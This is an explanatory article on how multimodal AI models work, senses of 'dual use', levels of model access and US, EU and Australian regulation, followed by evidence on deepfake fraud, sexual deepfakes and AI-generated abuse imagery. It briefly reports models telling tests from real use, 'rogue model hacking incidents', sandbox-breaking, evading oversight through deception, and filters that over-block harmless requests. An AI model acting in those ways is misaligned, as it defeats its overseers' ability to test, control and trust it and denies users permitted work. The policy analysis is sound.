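# Dual-use multimodal AI and national regulation of access to frontier models

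## What multimodal models are and how people get access to them

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. A person can photograph a broken pump and ask the model which part to replace, or type a sentence and receive a short video. The technology is dual-use, meaning the abilities that make it helpful can also be used to cause serious harm. Some people therefore think governments should study these models, assess them and, where the danger warrants it, restrict who may use them. How far a government could do so depends on how the models work and how they reach their users. A company can turn customers away from a model it runs on its own servers, but not from one it has published as a file.

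### From a photograph to an answer

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model processes the whole sequence and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. The vectors don't have to come from text, so the same model can process a picture if software can turn it into a sequence of vectors of the right length.

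Suppose someone photographs a street sign and asks, "Can I park here on Sunday?" The software shrinks the photograph to a fixed size, say 224 by 224 pixels, and cuts it into 14 rows of 14 square patches, or 196 in total. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so it has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. Current models accept much larger pictures and produce many more patches, but they can use the same method.

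The patches then go to an encoder, a neural network trained on very large numbers of images. The encoder converts each patch into a vector and adds the patch's position in the picture. Each layer of the network then adjusts every vector based on the others. For example, a white patch with a dark edge could be part of almost anything, but the neighbouring patches can show that it is the left half of an "S". By the last layer, each vector contains information about its patch and what surrounds it.

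A smaller connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Developers train this network on pictures paired with captions or with questions and answers, and adjust it until the image vectors help the language model predict the right text.

The language model now receives a single sequence of 196 vectors from the photograph followed by about ten from the question. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates, for each position, a weighted mixture of the information at other positions. The weights depend on the content, so the position that holds "Sunday" can draw heavily on the few patches that show the bottom line of the sign. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, as it would for a question without a picture.

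Sound and video follow the same pattern. Software cuts an audio recording into short slices and encodes each one. For video, it samples frames, encodes them the way it encodes photographs, and adds the time at which each one occurred. The sequences get long quickly. A minute of video sampled at one frame a second, with 196 vectors a frame, produces 11,760 vectors. Some developers leave out the separate encoder and train a single network on mixed data from the start.

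Generating a picture usually takes another kind of model, the diffusion model. To train one, developers take an existing picture, mix in a known amount of random noise and have a network estimate the noise. In symbols, the noisy picture is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the step number t rises. The network receives x_t, the step number and a caption, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the true ε. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate and repeats, often some dozens of times. The user's text takes the place of the caption and steers every step. Some generators instead build an image piece by piece, in the way a language model builds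 a sentence, and companies do not always disclose which method a product uses.

### Interpreting media and generating it

Many AI models sold as multimodal accept media as input but produce only text. Claude Fable 5.2, the top general model of the US company Anthropic, accepts text and images and returns text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's round-up. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, lists the same inputs and output for the leading model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and adds that it does not support audio or video. Other models accept more kinds of input. Meta advertises "native understanding of text, images, audio and video" for its Muse Ember, in a post that ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reproduces.

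Muse Ember is Meta's smallest model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new "frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Astra handles two kinds of input and costs $8 per million input tokens, while Muse Ember handles four and costs $0.10. The number of input types a model accepts is therefore a poor guide to its capability, and a rule for multimodal models would cover a very different set of products from a rule for frontier models.

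Generators work in the opposite direction. OpenAI released Images 2.6, which creates and edits pictures, on 4 November 2026. Google's Genie 4 turns a text prompt or a reference image into a world that the user can move through and alter, at 24 frames a second (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026). Both count as multimodal even when the user supplies only text, because they turn that text into pictures.

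A few models do both jobs. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Omni* promises any kind of output from any kind of input, "starting with video". The November version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes 15-second clips and lets the user revise them in conversation. It does not yet deliver everything the page promises, and Google DeepMind still offers separate models for images, speech, film-like video and music. Users can find it hard to tell whether one model did both jobs. When someone sends a photograph to a chat service and gets another back, the service may have passed the request to a second model behind the same window.

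The distinction matters for regulation. A deepfake, generated or altered media that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something, comes from a generator. The models that Anthropic restricted in 2026, for reasons related to cybersecurity and biology, take in images but output text.

### Training, weights and safeguards

To train a model, developers adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples or score well on the tasks that the developers have set. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are the product of an expensive process, but anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. At two bytes per number, a model with 27 billion parameters is a 54-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

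Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data and at far lower cost than the original training. It can teach a model the vocabulary of a hospital's radiology department, but can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or make the service around it block them. Developers train refusals into the model's weights, while the blocking software runs separately on the company's servers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by risk. When the classifiers detect a request to write code that exploits a software flaw, or one that involves most kinds of biology research, an older Claude model answers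 instead of Fable. Opus 4.8 handles the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles the biology requests.

Such filters also block some harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) when the first Fable model came out in June. The company said it had set the filters conservatively, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. By Anthropic's own count, early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version, and the company says protection is as robust as before.

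### Levels of access

Whether a safeguard stays in place depends on who holds the weights. Developers distribute models in roughly five ways, which differ in who controls the model.

| Level | What the user gets | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw access | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Nothing, unless the developer invites outside testers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
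| Web service or programming interface | Answers from a server | The developer, and any company that resells the service or builds on it | The developer or the reseller | The developer; customers only where it offers fine-tuning |
| Vetted access | Answers from a server, often with fewer safeguards, after a check of identity and purpose | The developer, which also knows who the user is | The developer | The developer |
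| Gated download | A copy of the weights, after an application or acceptance of a licence | Whoever runs the copy | The developer can refuse new applicants but cannot recall copies | Anyone with a copy |
| Free download | A copy of the weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies exist | Anyone with a copy |

A model may be in use before any customer can buy it. Before the November release, Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, for software migrations that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as otherwise infeasible. In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two outside groups, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model. Safeguards are optional at this stage, and Anthropic ran another of its models, Opus 5.5, with them switched off for a benchmark on finding known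 software flaws.

Most people use multimodal models through an app or a website. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the results. The developer decides what each customer gets. Google gives anyone with a Google account three free Omni 1.2 Flash videos a month. It reserves the consumer version of Genie 4 for eligible subscribers to its Ultra plan, while developers can reach the same model through the API. A Gemini feature that carries out chores is free in six countries but can make telephone calls and payments only in the United States. These are commercial choices, but they show that companies can already restrict access by country, payment and function. A government that wanted to restrict access to hosted models could ask companies to use the same controls.

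The developer can also change or retire a hosted model without the customer's consent. TecAdmin lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, after which software that depends on it may need to switch to another model. Customers are less able to change a model themselves. For example, TrustList notes that OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A developer's control over a hosted model still has gaps. Fable 5.2 is also sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and people can use a model through an app that another business has built on an API. The developer may then see a request without knowing who made it. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is trying to defend against distillation.

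Vetted access means access only for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The clearest example of 2026 is Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model sold at the same price. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards. In June Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in a project with the US government. By November any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to one of two verification programmes. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic need not vet them for the programme because the product limits what they can use the model for. These arrangements work because the weights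 never leave the servers, so Anthropic can close the account of an approved customer who turns out to be untrustworthy.

Downloading a model ends that arrangement. Under gated download, the developer checks the applicant once, or only asks them to accept a licence, and then provides a file that works without further contact. Free download skips the check. Models that anyone can download, run and alter are called open-weight models, and multimodal ones are easy to find. gen-ai.news' *vLLM Semantic Router Releases d3-ultra* (2026) describes one from October with 27 billion parameters, which takes text, images and video and returns a probability for each of several possible answers. There is little reason to fear this model, because it only sorts inputs and generates no media. Still, its developers cannot recall it, and they would be equally unable to recall an open-weight model that produced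 perfect forgeries.

The November flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are all hosted, and nobody outside the companies can download them. A company can offer both hosted and open models. Google, for example, keeps Gemini on its servers and publishes Gemma, a separate family of open models.

### How governments first took up the subject

Australia's government sought advice on multimodal models in February 2023, when ChatGPT still handled only text. The Minister for Industry and Science, Ed Husic, requested it through the National Science and Technology Council, and the country's learned academies delivered it in March. *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) addressed two questions. The first was what opportunities and risks large language models and "multimodal foundation models" would bring over the next two,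 five and ten years. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The second was what strategies other advanced economies had adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT. On 1 June the government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The academies called it timely the same day in *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), a notice from ATSE, the technology and engineering academy.

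Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum brings together four regulators with enforcement powers, responsible for competition and consumer protection, communications and media, online safety, and privacy. Its working paper on multimodal foundation models is dated August 2024, and Nickels (2024), in *Digital Platform Regulators Forum paper on Multimodal Foundation Models*, reported its publication on 20 September. It was the third in a series, after papers on the harms of algorithms and on language models that generate text. The forum extended the series because generative AI was spreading quickly into images, audio and video, according to *Digital platform regulators release working paper on multimodal foundation models*, a notice from ACMA, the communications and media regulator. The paper examined what the models meant for each regulator's existing role, a narrower question than who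 should be allowed to use them.

The forum's definition was also narrower. ACMA describes the models as generative AI that can "process and output multiple data types". Read strictly, this excludes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which accept images but answer only in text. The definition fits the products that worried regulators in 2024, and the one risk the notice singles out is the growing use of deepfake images and videos.

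## Dual use, misuse and unintended harm

Officials use the term "dual use" in three main ways. Export-control authorities apply it to goods with both civil and military applications, and public health bodies apply it to research that someone could misapply to do harm. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government also formally defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size, generality and danger. Each sense is narrower than the everyday one of a helpful technology that can also do serious harm. A model can fit one sense but not the others, so a proposal to restrict "dual-use AI" could cover very different sets of products depending on the sense used.

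### Civil and military goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls on the export of most commercial goods and technology. BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with both civil uses and uses in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the EU's 2021 regulation, gives a similar definition that expressly includes software.

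A lorry or a laptop would meet either definition, so neither authority relies on the definition alone. The EU keeps a list of items whose export needs authorisation, including nuclear materials, lasers and navigation equipment. An item that isn't on the list still needs authorisation if, for example, the buyer intends it for a chemical weapon or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The US rules extend beyond dual-use items to anything that warrants control, unless another agency has exclusive control of its export.

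AI models fit awkwardly into export controls. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from the definition of dual use in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Both Wassenaar and the EU regulation cover software for developing weapons but exclude software that is "generally available to the public". A general-purpose model may help develop weapons even though it wasn't built for that purpose, and an open-weight model appears to fall under the exemption. The brief found no international agreement on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use.

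### Research that someone could misapply

In the life sciences, dual-use concerns extend to knowledge, and the misuse need not be military. In its account of World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, the Gene Drive Network describes dual-use research as work that is meant to bring a clear benefit but that someone could misapply to do harm. For instance, an experiment on how a virus adapts to a new host might help vaccine designers but also show someone how to make the virus more dangerous.

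This sense can include accidents. WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* refers to misuse "either inadvertently or deliberately", and WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use* mentions both malicious use and inadvertent harm. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential. The developer of a general-purpose model has even less information for predicting harm, because its customers choose the tasks after release.

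The US government has since moved away from the label, replacing its 2024 policy on "dual use research of concern" in July 2026, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* from ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office. The new policy ends federal funding for the research that poses the highest risks to society without benefits to match. One of its two categories is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous" (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

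AI has only a small part in the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor advances where AI and biology meet, but that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

### The "dual-use foundation model" of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), an AI model was a dual-use foundation model if it met all of these criteria:

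- its developers trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it showed high levels of performance, or someone could easily modify it to show them, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

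The order gave three examples of such dangers, introduced by "such as", which left room for others. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of potential targets. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

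The last example hardly concerns use, since operators could lose control of a model without anyone intending it. The drafters therefore classed one kind of unintended harm as dual use.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from this definition, so Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, would have had the same status. The definition's wording about easy modification also mattered for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

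The definition did not mention images, sound or video, so a multimodal model could meet it only through its capabilities. The 27-billion-parameter model from October 2026 that sorts text, images and video is large enough but seems to lack any dangerous ability. An image generator with three billion parameters would have been too small, however convincing its forgeries. The order dealt with generated media under a separate term, "synthetic content".

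Companies developing these models had to report to the government on their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. Until officials settled the technical details, the duty applied to models above a compute threshold. These provisions didn't limit who could use a model.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and confirmed this in a March letter to Congress, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order.

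Some of its vocabulary remained in use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had based a study of open-weight models on the definition. The study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), notes in its glossary that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without the size requirement, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. The glossary was still on NTIA's website in June 2026.

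New US policy no longer uses dual use as a legal category. Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead concerns "covered frontier models", which it does not define. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nonetheless finds that the order treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, much as the Wassenaar Arrangement treats lasers and avionics.

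The 2026 designation is also narrower in that it depends only on cyber capability, while the 2023 examples included biological weapons and loss of control. A model that produced perfect video forgeries would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Dual use is a property of a technology, so a model can be dual-use even if nobody ever does harm with it. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. Unintended harm is harm that neither the user nor the developer wanted, and it comes from a model's errors or unexpected behaviour.

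The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, uses a similar division for general-purpose AI as a whole:

| Category | Source of the harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People who deliberately use AI to cause harm | Fraud with a cloned voice, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons |
| Malfunctions | Systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways | Invented facts, faulty code, loss of control |
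| Systemic risks | Widespread use across society and the economy | Lost jobs, weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI |

Malfunctions correspond to unintended harm. Systemic risks are separate because they can arise even when every model works properly and every user means well. For example, a newspaper can replace its junior writers with a reliable model without any misuse or malfunction.

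The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under EU law but a misuse risk in the scheme above.

The experts caution that their categories overlap and do not cover everything. For example, their chapter on malicious use discusses dependence on AI, which can develop without anyone intending it. The evidence behind the categories is also uneven. The report draws on work published before December 2025, and judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. By August 2026, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, could refer in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) to numerous recent disclosures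 of "rogue model hacking incidents". Such incidents may not amount to full loss of control, but they make the earlier judgement less reassuring.

A better model can reduce unintended harm while making misuse more effective. If a developer improves a model's ability to read aerial photographs, the model will mistake fewer hospitals for warehouses, but it will also give more accurate help to someone planning to attack a hospital. Testing a model for errors therefore does not show how dangerous it would be if misused.

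### Hard cases

A person who is about to lose the ability to speak can use a speech generator trained on old recordings to create a synthetic version of their own voice. A fraudster can use the same generator to clone someone's voice from a social media clip, then phone that person's parents and ask for money. The two clones may be equally good, but they differ in whether the speaker agreed and whether the listener knows who is speaking.

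The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fraud in which executives authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. It also cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Export-control authorities might not count a voice generator as dual-use, because it has no obvious military use, and it could easily be too small for the 2023 definition. It is dual-use only in the everyday sense of having both good and harmful uses. It can also cause unintended harm, if a patient's device says something the patient didn't mean, and have a systemic effect, if people stop trusting telephone calls altogether.

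Satellite-image analysis has both civil and military uses. A model that compares pictures from before and after a flood can map which bridges still stand. A relief agency can use the map to route its lorries, and an army can use the same map to choose which bridges to bomb. Military use is not automatically misuse. Many people would accept that a country under invasion may target the invader's supply lines. Whether they call an attack misuse depends on who is fighting and whether the attack is lawful, and no test of the model can settle those questions. A deliberate attack can also cause unintended harm, for example if the model labels a refugee convoy as military vehicles.

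A camera can record a crime or help someone commit blackmail, and a photo editor can restore a family portrait or forge evidence. Both are dual-use in the everyday sense, but few people would want to require a license to buy either. Courts can punish the blackmailer or the forger instead.

AI image generators do some of the same work as photo editors, but the main reason to treat them differently is that they require much less skill and time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that accessible AI tools have substantially lowered the barrier to making harmful synthetic content at scale. Many of these tools cost little or nothing, require no expertise and allow anonymous use. A teenager who could never have edited a convincing nude image of a classmate can now produce one with an app. Although this is a difference of degree, a large enough difference can justify a different rule.

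### Whether so broad a notion can guide regulation

An official learns very little from hearing that a model is dual-use if cameras, laptops and lorries are all dual-use too. The Centre for Future Generations raises a related problem. Dual-use controls work by identifying specific uses of a technology, which is hard for general-purpose AI because even testing for everything a model can do is difficult.

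Defenders of the notion of dual use can reply that it only identifies where to look, and that further distinctions depend on how severe the harm is and how much the model adds to what people could already do. Existing rules work roughly this way. The EU controls listed items and dangerous end uses, and does not treat everything with a military application alike. The new US policy on biology singles out the research with the gravest potential consequences. The 2023 order required a "serious risk" and, in its weapons example, a substantially lower barrier for non-experts. NTIA framed its study around marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from other available means.

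The reply works for cameras. People can use them to commit serious crimes, but one more camera on the market adds almost nothing to that risk. The reply also explains why a voice generator might warrant some rules, but not the same rules as a model that could help someone cause an epidemic.

Risk-based regulation, which ranks activities by risk and concentrates on the worst, works less well when nobody can estimate how severe a harm would be or how much a technology adds to the risk. EU meat inspectors can use this approach because they can test a carcass for salmonella. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. An official may know that an epidemic would be catastrophic, but not whether a given model doubles the likelihood of one or leaves it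 unchanged. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust precise risk scores but a weaker one to abandon ranking, because even a rough ranking would separate a photo editor from a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

Fry also objects that any ranking of risks involves a judgement about whose interests matter most. The criteria in the 2023 order, for instance, concerned national security, the national economy, and public health and safety, and none of the order's three examples involved sexual images. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and finds that such material disproportionately targets women and girls. One such video can gravely harm the person it shows without threatening national security. Officials can still sort risks by severity, as long as they say whose harm they are measuring and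 don't assume that protecting national security protects everyone.

### The argument in five premises

The case for assessing multimodal models and restricting access to some of them rests on five claims:

1. Multimodal models can serve serious misuse or cause serious unintended harm.
2. They add materially to what people could already do.
3. Governments cannot judge this without assessing the models themselves.
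4. Where the danger is grave, restricting access lowers it at acceptable cost.
5. Restriction is workable even though the technology spreads.

Different policies need different parts of this list.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Police and courts should pursue people who commit serious crimes with AI | The misuse half of 1 |
| Governments should assess multimodal models | 1, 2 and 3 |
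| Governments should restrict who may use some of them | All five |

A prosecutor does not need to show that a voice clone added anything to older methods of fraud. Fraud is a crime either way.

The case for assessment depends on added capability, because there is little point in examining a model that can only do what a search engine already does. But a weak version of premise 2 is enough. It need only be plausible that some models add materially to the danger, since officials would use assessments to find out which ones do. They should have good evidence that a particular model adds to the danger before they restrict it.

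Premise 3 is open to dispute because governments could rely on developers' own tests. The 2023 order did this in part by requiring companies to report their results. But developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Government tests have limits too. The same report finds that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. These findings weaken confidence in any assessment, whoever performs it, but they don't show that officials would judge better without one.

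After reviewing 332 public comments on open-weight models, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence before acting, possibly by restricting access. It also recognized that, under this approach, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

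The case for restriction also depends on premises 4 and 5, and premise 4 is much stronger for misuse than for unintended harm. Checking customers' identities can keep a model away from a fraudster, but it does little to prevent harm when a careful hospital's model misreads an X-ray, because the hospital would pass the check. For unintended harm, a government would more often want the developer to fix the model, or the hospital to stop using it for that task. Restriction can also cause harm beyond the loss to honest users. The Center for American Progress, which is sharply critical of the Trump administration, warns that officials who control access in secret could favour allies or punish companies they dislike.

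Premise 5 concerns enforcement. A government could have strong evidence that a model is dangerous but no effective way to restrict it if thousands of people already have copies of the weights.

The US order of June 2026 tried to separate the assessment of models from their restriction. Developers could volunteer a covered frontier model for government examination up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The relevant section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to the Center for American Progress, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos ten days after the order, which removed them from public access. The think tank calls the result a de facto licensing system, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The concern was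 the models' cyber capability, not their ability to read images.

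## Deliberate misuse of models that see, hear and generate media

According to the misuse half of premise 1, people can deliberately do serious harm with a multimodal model's help. The evidence is much better for models that generate media than for models that interpret it, because people who lose money to a cloned voice or find fake nudes of themselves online can complain to the police or a hotline, and officials can count the complaints. If a stalker works out someone's address from a holiday photograph, the victim may never learn how. Most of what is known about the misuse of models that interpret media comes from capability tests, journalists' investigations and developers' published reports on customers they have banned.

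### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

To impersonate someone by telephone, a fraudster used to need a talent for mimicry or a victim who barely knew the real person. Impersonating someone on a video call was nearly impossible. Models that generate voices and video remove the need for talent, and a gang can use them on hundreds of victims at once.

The best-known case involved Arup, a UK engineering consultancy. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports that an employee in its Hong Kong office transferred HK$200 million, about $26 million, after a conference call in which fraudsters used generated video to pose as senior executives. The fraudsters had worked from publicly available video and audio. The article places the case in 2026, but Hong Kong police announced it in February 2024. Police said at the time that the employee had doubted the first message he received but put his doubts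 aside after seeing and hearing people he took for colleagues. *Deepfake fraud goes industrial*, in The News International, reports that a finance officer at a multinational in Singapore lost about $500,000 in much the same way in 2025.

Some impostors use deepfakes to seek jobs rather than money transfers. The head of Evoke, an AI security firm, nearly hired an engineer after a video interview, according to Tech Digest's *Deepfake fraud on ‘industrial scale’ as barriers to entry disappear* (2026). He noticed soft edges around the candidate and a glitchy background, and a technical analysis confirmed that the video was a deepfake. The motive was unclear, but a fake employee might want the salary or the company's secrets.

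The best source for totals is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, a US organisation for older people. The table compares these losses with all reported losses in the same categories, with shares calculated from the bureau's figures.

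| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
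| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

These shares are probably too low, because they depend on victims recognising that AI was involved, and the FBI believes that many investment victims do not. But some victims may also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a skilled human's performance. The totals also include scams that used chatbots to write text, so they overstate what voice and video generators contributed. The bureau's closest figure to a count for cloned voices covers "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these in 2025.

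British fraud figures also do not show how much of the loss involved AI. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% on the year before. Within that total, losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose 19%, to £576.4 million. The association says organised groups increasingly use deepfakes and cloned voices, and IBTimes UK reports the warning without estimating how much of the loss they caused. Reports also conflict over what a larger figure measures. Tech Digest gives £9.4 billion as UK consumers' losses to fraud of every kind in the nine months to November 2025, but The News International presents the same sum as losses to AI scams.

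Fraud is a serious misuse of generators because the harm is real and a single case can be ruinous. This is true whether or not generators now drive most fraud, a claim the FBI's figures don't support.

### Whether people can tell

This kind of fraud works only if the victim believes the fake is real. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to classify faces as real or generated. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group of 219 people, who received training and were told after each face whether they had been right, reached 59%.

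Listeners did better with speech in an experiment reported in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023). The 529 participants spotted generated clips 73% of the time, with no difference between English and Mandarin, and examples of generated speech helped them only slightly. Both experiments used generators that are now several years old. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not statistically distinguishable from chance.

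Laboratory results can overstate or understate how well people detect fakes in real life. The participants knew that some items were fake and were looking for them, while someone who hears a daughter crying on the phone is not checking whether the voice is real. But people outside the laboratory have more to go on than the clip. They can hang up and ring the daughter's own number, and a company can require a second approval for large transfers. The Arup employee first became suspicious because of what the message asked him to do, but he dropped his suspicion because of what he then saw and heard.

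### Sexual images of real people

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary clothed photograph into a fake nude, a task that used to require skilled manual work. People can be victims without ever having taken an intimate picture, so following the old advice not to share such pictures no longer protects them.

Surveys measure how common sexual deepfakes are better than police records do, since many victims tell nobody. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and 2.2% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share such images of them. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, one in 17 reported being a victim of deepfake nudes and one in eight said they knew a victim. Both surveys can miss victims who don't know the images exist, for example because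 they circulate only in a private group.

The offenders are often young as well. South Korean police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers.

In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a helpline run by the charity Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for abuse material in 268 of the 2026 reports, up from 221 in all of 2025. The helpline does not separate AI from older kinds of image editing, and it has asked children about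 fake imagery only since 2025, so part of the rise may come from more children knowing about the option.

Sexualised fake images can do harm even when nobody is deceived. A classmate who knows that a picture is fake can still share it, and the girl in it still has to go to school. Labels and detection tools, which help against fraud, therefore do little to help her. The number of such images can also rise suddenly when a popular service relaxes its safeguards, as in January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children in bulk.

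### Child sexual abuse material

Generators let offenders make new abuse images without access to a child, but the images are not victimless. Offenders often train models on images of real victims, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and analysts regularly see new pictures of children whom they recognise from older abuse material. They have also found subscription sites that let customers generate images of particular children, some of them recognisable victims.

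Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as criminal in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Most showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13. The count excludes video, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

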